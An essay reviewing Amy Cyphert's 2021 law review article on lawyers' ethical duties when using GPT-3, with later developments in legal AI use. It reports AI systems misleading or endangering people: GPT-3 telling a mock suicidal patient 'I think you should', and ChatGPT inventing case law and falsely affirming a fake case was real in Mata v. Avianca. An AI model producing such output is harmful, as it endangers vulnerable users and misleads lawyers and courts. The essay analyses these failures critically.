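# Amy Cyphert's "A Human Being Wrote This Law Review Article ..."

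## What did the article expect GPT-3 to do for lawyers?

Amy Cyphert's *A Human Being Wrote This Law Review Article* is about lawyers' use of GPT-3, a large language model that can write because it has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. The article appeared in the UC Davis Law Review (volume 55, page 401) in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT made such programs widely known. Cyphert expected lawyers to adopt GPT-3 widely and thought it might lower their clients' bills. Her main worry was prejudice in what it wrote. She presents the article as the first to apply the profession's ethics guidance to GPT-3, and she finds that guidance inadequate.

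Cyphert was then a lecturer at the West Virginia University College of Law, where she is now an associate professor, according to WVU Law's *Amy Cyphert*. Before that she was a commercial litigator in New York. Her course on AI and the law dates to 2020 (WVU Law, 2024). Students in an early run of the course discussed deepfake videos and whether an algorithm can be biased, according to WVU Law's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and the law*. She had also published on prediction tools, including a 2020 article on an algorithm that scores federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. The article argued that the algorithm's scores are racially uneven because criminal records are. Her earlier work on programs that rank people probably explains a good deal of what she looked for in GPT-3, a program that writes.

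### The model

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened it to selected testers the next month. By March 2021, the company reported that more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 and that it was generating 4.5 billion words a day. GPT-3 takes a few lines of text, predicts what is likely to follow, and keeps going. Cyphert compares this to a school worksheet on which a square follows two triangles and the child has to work out what comes next. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, while its predecessor, GPT-2, has 1.5 billion.

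GPT-3's training text came mostly from the web. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that 60% of the training mix came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a huge scrape of websites, 22% from a collection called WebText2, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. Cyphert emphasizes the discussion site Reddit as a source and suspects it of causing some of the model's uglier output. The link is real but looser than she suggests. WebText2 expands an older collection, WebText. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) describes an open reproduction of WebText, which consists of websites that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit users chose those pages but mostly did not write them. Reddit's own threads may also have been included through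 Common Crawl, according to the press report Cyphert cites.

Cyphert repeats a Financial Times claim that GPT-3 processes about 45 billion times as many words as a person meets in a lifetime, which cannot be right. Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, estimate that a 60-year-old who got all language from conversation would have met about 700 million words. Someone who read at top speed for 16 hours a day would reach 6.3 billion by the same age. GPT-3's training text is therefore something like 50 to 430 lifetimes' worth, or a bit less, since tokens are shorter than words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) also puts 3 billion words well above what a human takes in over a lifetime. The claim would still be wrong if it referred to the words GPT-3 writes, since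 at 4.5 billion a day it would need some 19 million years to write that many. The legal argument doesn't depend on the figure, but this part of the article was meant to teach lawyers the technology.

Cyphert writes that a firm could customize GPT-3 by training it on the firm's own purchasing contracts or motions in limine (requests to keep evidence away from the jury), and that this is easy because GPT-3 is a "few-shot" learner. This confuses two techniques, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples into the input and the model continues the pattern. The model does not change, and the examples do not carry over to the next request. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on the user's documents. Brown and colleagues say that fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Their few-shot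 tests mostly used 10 to 100, because that is what fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could read at once. They did not fine-tune GPT-3. Amodei, in *Dario Amodei Press Statement OpenAI*, likewise describes few-shot learning as something to do "instead of" fine-tuning.

Cyphert credits GPT-3 with both the ease of prompting and the depth of fine-tuning. OpenAI's announcement did promise that users could train the model on datasets "small or large", but a lawyer who pasted two sample clauses into a prompt had not taught GPT-3 the firm's style. A firm's store of contracts would not fit in a prompt either, because the 2,048-token window holds only a few pages. The two methods also performed differently. On Natural Questions, a test of detailed factual knowledge, GPT-3 answered 14.6% correctly with no examples and 29.9% with them, while a smaller fine-tuned model, also working without reference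 material, answered 36.6% correctly.

### Why lawyers would want it

Lawyers were already using AI in 2021, many of them without realizing it. It ran the search engines in Westlaw and Lexis, and other tools picked out relevant documents in lawsuits or forecast judges' decisions. Cyphert gives two reasons for thinking GPT-3 would spread further. The first is that it produces text, which is most of what lawyers sell, while the earlier tools mostly sorted or searched it. She draws on Rudy DeFelice, who wrote of legal organizations that "documents are our widget" and imagined GPT-3 helping with first drafts of memoranda, contracts and policy manuals.

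In a footnote, Cyphert cites a contest in reviewing contracts as evidence that AI can beat lawyers at drafting them. LawGeex's software took 26 seconds to review five existing nondisclosure agreements and was 94% accurate, while twenty lawyers took 92 minutes on average and were 85% accurate. For GPT-3's drafting, she has demonstrations by early users but no comparable test.

Her other reason is that GPT-3 was adaptable. Someone with no technical training could steer it toward a particular kind of document by giving it a few examples. Her best illustration is a demonstration of this technique, called few-shot prompting, that a tester named Michael Tefula posted on Twitter in July 2020. Tefula gave GPT-3 two investment-agreement clauses, each paired with a plain-English version, and then a new clause to translate.

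The new clause covers a sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets, or a sale of shares that gives someone else control. Either event counts as a liquidation, and the parties divide the proceeds under paragraph 3. If the Series A shareholders (one round of investors) have already received a special dividend, it is deducted from their "Liquidation Preference", the amount they collect before other shareholders get anything. In GPT-3's version, if the company is sold "or a new owner takes control", the proceeds are distributed "as in the liquidation clause above", and any special dividend counts as "an initial payment towards the Series A investors".

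The translation reads well and keeps the gist, but it loses some of the law. A company that sells its assets still exists and has the same shareholders, so few lay readers would describe that as the company being sold. The translation also omits "substantially all," a threshold that people can dispute. Finally, it seems to cover a new owner who takes control without buying existing shares, for instance by buying newly issued ones, which the original clause does not cover.

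The worst slip is in the sentence about the dividend. Suppose the investors' preference is $5 million and they have already received a special dividend of $1 million. Under the original, they take $4 million from the sale before anyone else is paid. The translation never mentions the preference, so a founder could think the investors keep the dividend and then collect the full $5 million. Cyphert says in a footnote that the translations were "not always" ideal and might serve as a decent first draft, but she doesn't discuss what this one left out. A lawyer who knows the clause would catch these slips quickly, but the client who needs the plain version would not.

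### People without lawyers

Cyphert's larger hope was that the same ability might help narrow the justice gap, the difference between the legal help people need and the help they can get or afford. The Legal Services Corporation, the largest single funder of civil legal aid in the United States, reported in 2017 that 86% of low-income Americans' civil legal problems in the past year had received inadequate or no legal help. Cyphert imagines a chatbot that a tenant could ask whether a landlord's conduct is legal and how to file a claim. It would recognize "kicked out" as eviction, find the right guidance and refer the tenant to local legal services. Labs at Stanford and Suffolk law schools had already built an online game, Learned Hands, in which lawyers and students label the legal issues in people's stories to train an algorithm to spot them.

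Cyphert advises great caution, because a biased chatbot would do the most harm to the people it was supposed to reach. Someone asking about race discrimination at work might get an answer that repeats the prejudice. She doubts that OpenAI will fix this soon. Blocking offensive words leaves the underlying model unchanged. Removing offensive text from the training data also removes useful material. Teaching a chatbot to avoid sensitive subjects requires it to recognize them, which depends on context.

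### The evidence of bias

Most of Cyphert's evidence comes from GPT-3's makers. Brown and colleagues tested the model for gender, racial and religious bias, and called the results preliminary. For gender, they gave it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of a male and a female word coming next. The male word was more likely for 83% of the occupations. The logarithm of the female-to-male probability ratio averaged −1.11 across all the occupations. The average fell to −2.14 when they put "competent" before the occupation, and was −1.15 with "incompetent". If these are natural logarithms, a male word was typically about three times as likely as a female one, and more than eight times as likely when the worker was described as competent.

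Cyphert oddly leaves out this experiment, although it is the one most like professional writing. She reports on the words that turned up near "he" and "she". For each prompt, such as "She was very", the researchers generated 800 short passages and counted the descriptive words. Among the words most skewed toward women, "beautiful" appeared 158 times and "gorgeous" 28 times, while the words most skewed toward men were less about looks. In a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, however, GPT-3 was the most accurate of the models. When the right answer was the person named by occupation, it did better with female pronouns (81.7%) than with male ones (76.7%).

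For race, the researchers again generated 800 passages per prompt, from openings such as "The Black man was very". They scored the accompanying words from −100 (most negative) to 100 (most positive). Across seven models of different sizes, "Black" ranked lowest in five and "Asian" highest in three, and the gaps narrowed slightly in the larger models. Cyphert reports the finding without its caveats, which are that the prompts pushed the models to talk about race and that a passage about slavery scores as negative whatever view it expresses. The religion test used prompts like "Christians are". "Terrorism" was among the ten words most associated with Islam in GPT-3's output. Cyphert mentions "smartest" from the list for Judaism, which also includes "racists".

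These experiments are decent evidence that GPT-3 had absorbed stereotypes, but they don't show how often one would appear in a lease or a letter to a client, where the prompt leaves much less room for it.

Cyphert takes her example of a chatbot in real use, or close to it, from medicine. In October 2020, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire reported in *Doctor GPT-3* that the health company Nabla had tested the model on tasks from booking appointments to diagnosis. OpenAI had warned against medical use, but the team tried it anyway to see what would happen. GPT-3 offered a 7pm appointment to a patient who had said 6pm was the latest they could come. It found the charge for an X-ray in a four-page insurance table but could not add up the charges for several exams. When a mock patient who felt very bad asked whether to commit suicide, it replied "I think you should", as quoted in the AI Incident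 Database.

No real patient was involved, and Riera and colleagues do not say how often such an answer came up. They also found that at a high "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, the same input could produce two opposite replies. Still, one such reply is enough to rule out an unsupervised chatbot for people in distress, and Cyphert's conclusion that law firms should not put GPT-3 on their websites seems right on this evidence. She gives less attention to another of the team's complaints, that GPT-3 very often gave wrong answers in good grammar, with no reference a doctor could check, and that a tired doctor might believe them. That was arguably the more useful warning for lawyers, whose work depends on citing authority.

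### The rules she had to work with

Cyphert connects these worries to lawyers' duties under the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association first issued in 1983. The rules bind lawyers only in the form their state adopts. Nearly every state has adopted a version, often with changes, and lawyers who break their state's version can face professional discipline.

Each of the Model Rules has official notes called comments. Under the preamble, the text of a rule is "authoritative", while the comments are "guides to interpretation" that add no obligations. Cyphert thought the rules on competence, supervision and bias were arguably adequate, so she aimed most of her proposals at the comments. Changing a comment is a milder step than changing a rule, but comments are supposed only to clarify what the rules already require of a lawyer using GPT-3.

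## What did the article say the ethics rules required, and what did it want changed?

Cyphert works out what ethics rules written before GPT-3 require of lawyers who use it. She derives fairly strict duties from Rules 1.1 (competence), 5.3 (supervision) and 8.4(g) (discrimination), and argues that most lawyers won't recognize these duties unless the ABA spells them out.

### Competence

Under Model Rule 1.1, a lawyer owes every client the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the case reasonably requires. In 2012 the ABA added to Comment 8 that lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". West Virginia, where Cyphert teaches, changed "should" to "must". Other states explained the duty through ethics opinions, which are bar associations' interpretations of existing rules. In 2015 California's bar gave lawyers who don't understand electronic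 evidence three choices: learn in time, bring in someone who does, or turn down the case. A lawyer who brings in an expert still has to supervise them.

Cyphert concludes that a lawyer "cannot use technology that they do not understand". She also thinks that most lawyers don't know the basics of how Westlaw and Lexis choose their search results, so this conclusion, taken literally, would put most of the profession in breach. Susan Nevelow Mart, whose 2017 comparison she cites, ran the same searches through six legal databases and found hardly any overlap among the top ten cases. A lawyer who uses only one database to save the client money may therefore file a weaker brief without realizing it. Cyphert suggests that not knowing how the databases work might break the rules, but she settles on a lower standard, which is that lawyers need a baseline knowledge of how a program reaches its results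 and what its limits are. She admits that even this is a lot to ask with machine learning, which experts can struggle to explain.

A lawyer using GPT-3 has to know that it can reproduce prejudice from its training text, makes "silly mistakes", and tends to repeat arguments lawyers have made before.

The warning about mistakes is right, but Cyphert's examples, mostly typos, make the danger look smaller than it was. Autocorrect turned "sua sponte" (on the court's own initiative) into "sea sponge" in an appeal brief, and a paralegal offered to settle a case for $10,000 instead of $100,000. A careful reader has a decent chance of catching slips like these. The missing liquidation preference in Tefula's translated clause is harder to spot, because the sentence reads well and only a comparison with the original reveals the gap. A fabricated citation can also read well, and a lawyer has to look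 it up to catch it. A lawyer who knows only that GPT-3 makes mistakes still doesn't know which of these checks to do.

Cyphert's point about repetition comes from her work on tools that predict reoffending, which carry the patterns of old criminal records into new scores. She reasons that GPT-3 will likewise suggest arguments from earlier motions, which helps with a routine motion but not with an attempt to overturn precedent. The analogy is loose, because a risk tool returns a score, whereas a lawyer can prompt GPT-3 for an unusual argument. She doesn't test the claim, but it is a sensible warning about first drafts, which will probably be conventional unless the lawyer asks for something else.

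### Supervision

Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyers who help lawyers, such as paralegals and secretaries. A supervising lawyer must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the helper's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own duties. What is reasonable depends partly on the helper's education, experience and reputation, and on the kind of work. The lawyer is not automatically responsible for everything the helper does.

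Cyphert concludes that a person must at least review everything GPT-3 writes for accuracy and appropriateness before a client or a court sees it. Lawyers can face discipline for signing a paralegal's draft without reading it closely, and she sees no reason to treat a program's draft differently. She also cites Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that it has evidentiary support and isn't frivolous.

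The word "person" is an obvious obstacle to applying Rule 5.3 to software. Cyphert argues that the ABA brought AI under the rule in 2012 by changing the end of the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance". She cites ABA Resolution 112, which she says made clear that the rule covers nonlawyers "whether human or not".

That phrase comes from the report accompanying the resolution, not the resolution itself. The ABA's Science and Technology Law Section prepared the report, according to Patrick Law Group's *The ABA Speaks on AI*. The resolution does not mention Rule 5.3. In it, the ABA's policy-making body, the House of Delegates, urged courts and lawyers to address AI issues such as bias, ethical use and the oversight of vendors, according to LawNext's *ABA Votes to Urge Legal Profession to Address Emerging Legal and Ethical* (2019). Such reports may carry much less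 weight than the resolutions. The American Bar Association (2020) printed a notice on the report to a different resolution that the views were the authors' own and that the House of Delegates had not approved them. If the same applies to the 2019 report, Cyphert is relying on one section's opinion, given seven years after the title changed, of what the new title meant.

Accounts of the 2012 changes point to a different purpose. ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing* describes them as a response to law firms' growing use of outside help and does not mention AI. The new comment to Rule 5.3 allowed lawyers to hire nonlawyers outside the firm if they made reasonable efforts to keep the work within the ethics rules. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2013) interviewed Andrew Perlman, a reporter for the commission behind the changes, and listed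 outsourcing among the biggest of them. The change from "assistants" to "assistance" in the rule's title fits this purpose well, since an outside scanning company helps lawyers without being their assistant.

Cyphert has one good piece of evidence from 2012. Comment 3 to Rule 5.3 gives "using an Internet-based service to store client information" as an example of nonlawyer assistance, so the drafters were thinking about computer services as well as people. But a lawyer can question the company that runs a storage service and hold it to a contract. The example therefore supports a duty to choose and use OpenAI's service with care, but it is weaker evidence that the program itself counts as a nonlawyer under the rule.

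The argument from the title also fails in jurisdictions that haven't changed the title. In May 2026, the District of Columbia's rule still had "Nonlawyer Assistants" in its title and still referred to "the person's conduct", according to a notice from the D.C. Court of Appeals (2026). Cyphert notes that several states have instead replaced "person" with "nonlawyer".

Cyphert's practical conclusion that a lawyer must check a GPT-3 draft before filing it holds even if Rule 5.3 covers only people. The duty of competence and Rule 11 would still require the check. Rule 5.3's criteria also fit software awkwardly, since a program has no education and its reputation may rest on marketing. A lawyer could instead ask how often the program makes mistakes in the kind of document being drafted, but Cyphert doesn't suggest replacement criteria.

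### Unauthorized practice

Cyphert adds that unsupervised use of GPT-3 might amount to the unauthorized practice of law, which means providing legal services without a licence. Model Rule 5.5 forbids lawyers from practising where they aren't authorized to, or helping anyone else do so. She calls this area of law underdeveloped and relies mainly on one case about overtime pay.

David Lola, a lawyer licensed in California, spent fifteen months in North Carolina reviewing documents for the law firm Skadden. He earned $25 an hour and worked 45 to 55 hours a week, with no extra pay for overtime. American employers must generally pay time and a half for hours beyond 40 a week, except to lawyers who are practising law. Lola said he wasn't practising law. He looked for search terms others had chosen, sorted the documents into categories others had set, and sometimes blacked out passages under a fixed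 protocol.

A trial judge dismissed the claim, but the federal appeals court in New York revived it in *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom* (2015). In an opinion by Judge Pooler, the court applied North Carolina law and decided that practising law there involves "at least a modicum of independent legal judgment". Lola claimed to have used none, and at that stage of the case the court had to assume his account was true.

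Cyphert takes from *Lola v Skadden* that, at least in document review, work a machine can do is not the practice of law. She quotes a sentence to that effect but omits its opening words, "The parties themselves agreed at oral argument", which Simon, Lindsay and colleagues include in *Lola v Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession*. One of the judges had asked Skadden's lawyer how the work could be the practice of law if a computer could do it. The lawyer replied that it would not be if a computer were doing it, but that Lola had done more than that. The court was partly recording a concession on a point that neither side had raised in its written arguments.

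Cyphert then argues that a lawyer who supervises GPT-3 and exercises independent judgment is safe, while anyone who "blindly uses the tool" to draft documents or give advice may be engaged in unauthorized practice. *Lola* supports the opposite conclusion about blind use. Someone who copies out GPT-3's draft without thinking has exercised no legal judgment, and a machine has done the work. On either test that person isn't practising law, so can't be doing so without authority. A licensed lawyer who did this would have a competence problem instead.

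She could have found better support elsewhere in the same opinion. Pooler quotes a North Carolina statute under which advising people on their legal rights counts as practising law, and a chatbot that tells tenants whether they have a claim comes close to that. The opinion also quotes North Carolina's state bar, which lets foreign assistants without an American licence draft contracts and court papers and do legal research, as long as a lawyer supervises them and they don't exercise independent legal judgment for the client. Cyphert recommends a very similar arrangement for GPT-3.

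The machine test has odd consequences as software improves. If a program can draft a routine lease from start to finish, drafting that lease would stop being the practice of law, even when a person does it, and someone with no licence could sell the service. Simon and colleagues predicted in 2018 that tasks would leave the practice of law this way, and that the profession's rules might no longer govern them. This would be awkward for Cyphert, because the documents GPT-3 handled best would be the first to fall outside the practice of law.

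Courts are unlikely to go that far based on this case. Simon and colleagues note that it set no binding precedent that document review falls outside the practice of law, and the parties soon settled for $75,000. In *Henig v. Quinn Emanuel*, another overtime case, a federal court found that a contract lawyer had used professional judgment when he tagged key documents and commented on which might be privileged, according to Law and the Workplace's *Federal Court Says Document Review by Contract Attorney Is Exempt Work* (2016). A test based on what the worker did is also more stable than one that changes with every new program.

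### Discrimination

Rule 8.4(g) makes it misconduct for lawyers to do anything in connection with their practice that they know or "reasonably should know" is harassment or discrimination. The rule lists race, sex, religion, disability and several other grounds. The ABA adopted it in 2016, after a failed attempt in 1994. Some states have since adopted it, while others have weakened or rejected it. Some state attorneys general argue that it is unconstitutional.

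Cyphert applies the rule to a law firm whose GPT-3 chatbot gives a client a prejudiced answer. The firm could hardly claim it didn't know about the bias, since OpenAI's researchers had published evidence of it. Lawyers have a duty to understand the bias well enough to know when to avoid the technology, though she doesn't expect them to remove it. That duty rules out GPT-3 chatbots until GPT-3's developers can effectively prevent racist and sexist output.

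That is good advice, but it isn't obvious that Rule 8.4(g) requires it. The rule covers the lawyer's conduct, and Cyphert doesn't explain why a chatbot's reply, or the decision to put the chatbot online, would count as discrimination by the lawyer. A firm that installs a chatbot to help tenants without testing it has been careless, which falls under the rules on competence and supervision. The argument that the firm discriminated would be stronger if it kept the chatbot running after complaints.

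### The proposed amendments

Cyphert makes four proposals, two of which are alternatives. She would amend Comment 8 to Rule 1.1 so that it requires lawyers to take continuing legal education (CLE) courses on the ethical use of AI, with each state setting the number of hours. The comment would also explain when a lawyer may rely on someone else's technical knowledge. Alternatively, the ABA could add a yearly technology credit to its model rule on CLE, which already calls for credits in ethics, diversity, and mental health and substance use. She admits few states have adopted those special credits.

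Cyphert wants Comment 3 to Rule 5.3 to make clear that lawyers must supervise AI systems as well as the technical staff who choose or run them, and to explain what reasonable efforts involve. She proposes a new comment to Rule 8.4(g) warning lawyers not to use AI without understanding its tendency toward bias. She also wants the ABA to provide free or low-cost training, because compulsory courses would burden small practices most. In 2020, 27% of lawyers practising alone told the ABA they had access to technology training, compared with 100% of those at firms with more than 500 lawyers.

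Cyphert calls the current guidance inadequate in the abstract, but in Part IV she allows that the rules themselves may be adequate and criticizes the comments as too vague. These statements are compatible if "guidance" means the comments, as she probably intended, but anyone who read only the abstract would expect her to find a gap in the rules.

The course requirement is harder to defend, because comments aren't meant to add obligations and a compulsory course would add one. Cyphert's best example is Florida, where lawyers must spend 3 of their 33 CLE hours every three years on technology. Florida made this change through its rule on legal education, and a lawyer who worked on it said there was almost no resistance. Florida's experience is a good argument for amending the ABA's model CLE rule, which Cyphert offers only as the alternative.

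Her proposed comment on bias has a similar flaw. She wants it to make clear that ignoring AI bias is professional misconduct, but Rule 8.4(g) forbids discrimination, and a lawyer could ignore the risk of bias without discriminating against anyone. Her change to Comment 3 is sounder because it would explain "reasonable efforts", a phrase already in Rule 5.3. But if "person" in that rule excludes software, a comment can't extend the rule to software.

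Cyphert acknowledges that amending the rules is slow. The ABA set up a commission in 1997 to review them, and the resulting amendments came in 2002, after 51 full days of meetings and more than a dozen public hearings. States can then take several more years to adopt a change, and she concedes that lawyers may be using GPT-4 or GPT-5 by then. Resolutions are quicker, but she calls Resolution 112 a "toothless tiger" because it gives lawyers so little detail. She argues that the stakes justify starting soon, with comments specific enough to guide lawyers but not so specific that they are out of date when published.

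The aim is reasonable, but she drafts no wording for any of the amendments, so it's hard to tell whether anyone could achieve it. Commentators she cites believe the ABA deliberately kept Comment 8 broad so that it wouldn't need constant revision. She also doesn't consider asking the ABA for an ethics opinion on AI, even though she draws on state opinions to explain competence. An opinion could have set out most of her reading of the rules without an amendment.

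### What the article leaves out

The most serious omission is confidentiality. Rule 1.6 generally forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without the client's informed consent. When Cyphert suggests training GPT-3 on a firm's own documents, she notes that testers uploaded theirs to a website such as OpenAI's Playground. She never asks whether the upload would reveal client information, who at OpenAI could read it, or whether a model fine-tuned on one client's contract might repeat its terms in another client's. She misses these questions even though she cites an Arizona opinion on protecting client files from theft, and the online storage example in Comment 3 is about client information.

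She also doesn't examine whether lawyers must tell clients or courts that they have used GPT-3. She could have started from the 2012 changes on outsourcing. The ABA Journal reported that a new comment to Rule 1.1 advised lawyers to ordinarily get a client's informed consent before retaining lawyers from outside the firm. If GPT-3 is enough like outside help for the duty to supervise to apply, lawyers may also need to tell clients they use it.

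Cyphert mentions two other rules but says they are outside her scope. One of these, Rule 2.1, requires lawyers to exercise independent professional judgment, and she asks whether relying on AI could conflict with it. That question is hard to set aside because her argument about unauthorized practice depends on the lawyer's independent judgment. She doesn't say how much of a GPT-3 draft a lawyer can accept before that judgment is no longer independent.

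Rule 1.5 forbids unreasonable fees. Cyphert asks whether it might oblige lawyers to use AI when that would save the client money. She cites an Ontario judge who cut a costs claim in 2018 partly because AI would have shortened the lawyer's preparation. In a footnote, she quotes Roy Simon, who thought that charging for ten hours of work that AI could do in ten minutes sounded excessive. Her hope that GPT-3 would reduce clients' bills depends a good deal on this rule, since a firm that drafts faster could otherwise keep the savings.

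## Were its predictions about the technology right?

Lawyers adopted AI that writes, as Cyphert expected, though they mostly used GPT-3's successors. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the American Bar Association's technology surveys, the share of lawyers who reported AI-based tools at their firms rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. The share is probably well above that now, since Westlaw has its own generative assistant, CoCounsel. Cyphert's prediction was easy to fulfill because she put no number or date on it. It was harder to predict from the early demonstrations how good the tools would be.

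### Did it help lawyers work?

In *Limits of Using Artificial Intelligence and GPT-3 in Patent Prosecution* (2022), Tu, Cyphert and Perl considered whether GPT-3 could write a harder kind of document, patent claims, which are the single sentences that define what an inventor owns. They thought it might do well because claims follow strict wording conventions and millions of patents are available digitally, already sorted by technology. Researchers had also trained GPT-2 on 55,890 claims, and it had produced new ones of reasonable quality.

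Small differences in wording matter a great deal in a patent claim. A claim to a stool "comprising" a seat and three legs generally covers a stool that also has a back, while a claim to a stool "consisting of" a seat and three legs does not. A model that writes fluently but treats the two phrases as synonyms could deprive an inventor of the patent's value. Tu and colleagues had no test of GPT-3 on such distinctions and extrapolated from other people's experiments with fiction and literary style, some of which had gone well. But two researchers reported that GPT-3 could not reliably sustain a coherent argument over a long text.

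Practitioners usually draft the claims first and then write the technical description to support them. The three authors said it was unclear whether GPT-3 could follow that process without further refinement. Their view is more cautious than Cyphert's 2021 article, but it is a weak check on that article. They also described the model's 175 billion parameters as its training data, which is another error in the technical explanations.

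Better evidence came from trials with law students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had 60 students at the University of Minnesota do four tasks, such as drafting a complaint and a contract, sometimes with GPT-4 and sometimes without. GPT-4 made the students consistently faster, but it improved the quality of their work only slightly and not on every task.

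Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues reported a larger trial with newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They randomly assigned 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan to do six tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. This time, both tools improved the quality of the work. Productivity, which combined quality and speed, rose on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent. Students using o1-preview handed in more invented material, while those using Vincent handed in about as much as students with no AI.

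This is fairly good evidence for Cyphert's view that such tools would help with drafting. The participants were students doing set exercises, though, and a practising lawyer who already has a good template may gain less. The trial also didn't measure whether clients pay less. But o1-preview is an old model by now, so the gains from a current one are more likely to be larger than smaller.

### Invented cases

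Cyphert's predictions were least accurate about the kinds of errors AI would make. She warned of slips like the "sea sponge", but lawyers' use of AI became notorious for fabricated citations, most famously in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York in 2019. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of his lawyers, needed decisions showing that the deadline had been paused. He asked ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. It supplied some, with case names, docket numbers and quotations, but six of the decisions did not exist. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, and they filed it on March 1, 2023.

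Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the cases, but Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the brief. In April the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to file copies of the decisions. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for them, and the lawyers filed the text it produced. They admitted where the cases came from only after Castel threatened them with sanctions in May. On June 22 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to the real judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the invented opinions. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

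Eight days before that ruling, the court in *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association* had dealt with invented citations from a plaintiff without a lawyer, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

Cyphert's rule that a person must review everything GPT-3 writes might not have prevented *Mata*, because both lawyers could have said that they had checked something. LoDuca testified that he read the brief to check that it flowed and had no large grammatical errors, and he looked up none of the cases. That sort of reading would catch obvious nonsense, such as a stray mention of a sea sponge, but not an invented case. Schwartz doubted one decision, asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and got the answer that it was.

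Cyphert asked for a review of accuracy, which would have stopped the brief if it meant finding each decision in a database and reading it. But her warning about typos would not have prompted that search. Her account of the technology was more useful. A lawyer who understood that GPT-3 predicts likely words would have had some reason to suspect that it could invent a plausible case, though Cyphert didn't draw that inference herself.

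### How common are they?

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about "hallucinations", meaning material that a model has made up. The database had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up*, 2025). In November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

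New cases now seem to be declining. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November, when the quarter was only a little over half finished. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may be due to late reporting. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, yet the database held only 690 in the middle of December 2025. Charlotin must have added most of the other 254 afterwards, and he will presumably find more from this autumn. A real decline is still plausible, especially if lawyers' use of AI has kept growing, but it is probably less steep than it looks.

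Charlotin thinks that hallucinations are not a major problem, given how few cases there are. He has a point, since courts receive an enormous number of filings, but his count is a minimum. He explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers court decisions, not all fake citations, so it misses any that nobody noticed. It also includes cases involving people who represented themselves, to whom lawyers' ethics rules don't apply. Both they and the lawyers had most often used chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

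The fabrications go beyond case names to quotations, testimony and witnesses. An Oregon court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief with at least 15 fabricated citations and at least nine quotations that appear nowhere in Oregon case law, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported. The brief also cited real cases for things they did not decide. That error is the hardest to catch, because the case exists and only someone who reads it will notice. In New Mexico, a defence lawyer's brief in a murder appeal contained police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. The state's Supreme Court fined him and held him in contempt, according to Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*. Catching those fabrications required comparing the brief with the trial record as well as checking its citations.

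The problem has reached West Virginia, Cyphert's own state. *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 justices of the state's Supreme Court confronted a lawyer about misquotations, inaccuracies and "fabricated" syllabus points in an AI-assisted filing. Syllabus points are the numbered statements of law that open the court's opinions, so the filing cited rules the court had never laid down.

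In an earlier West Virginia case, *Jon H. v. Lydia M.* (2025), a lawyer avoided sanctions after her staff drafted a motion with generative AI. When she found out, she promptly told the family court and filed the disclosure it asked for. The state's intermediate appeals court upheld the decision not to sanction her, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Cyphert compared GPT-3 to a paralegal but did not consider a paralegal who uses GPT-3 without telling the lawyer, which is arguably the more common supervision problem.

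Penalties for lawyers who aren't candid can be far heavier than the fine in *Mata*. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). The invented cases were only part of the reason, since she had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in judgments.

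### Are specialist tools safer?

Legal publishers responded with tools that search a database of real law and give the results to the model before it answers. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, should make invented cases rarer, but it does not eliminate errors. In the best-known test, Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to Lexis and Westlaw products in 2024. They found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes, and published the results in a journal in 2025.

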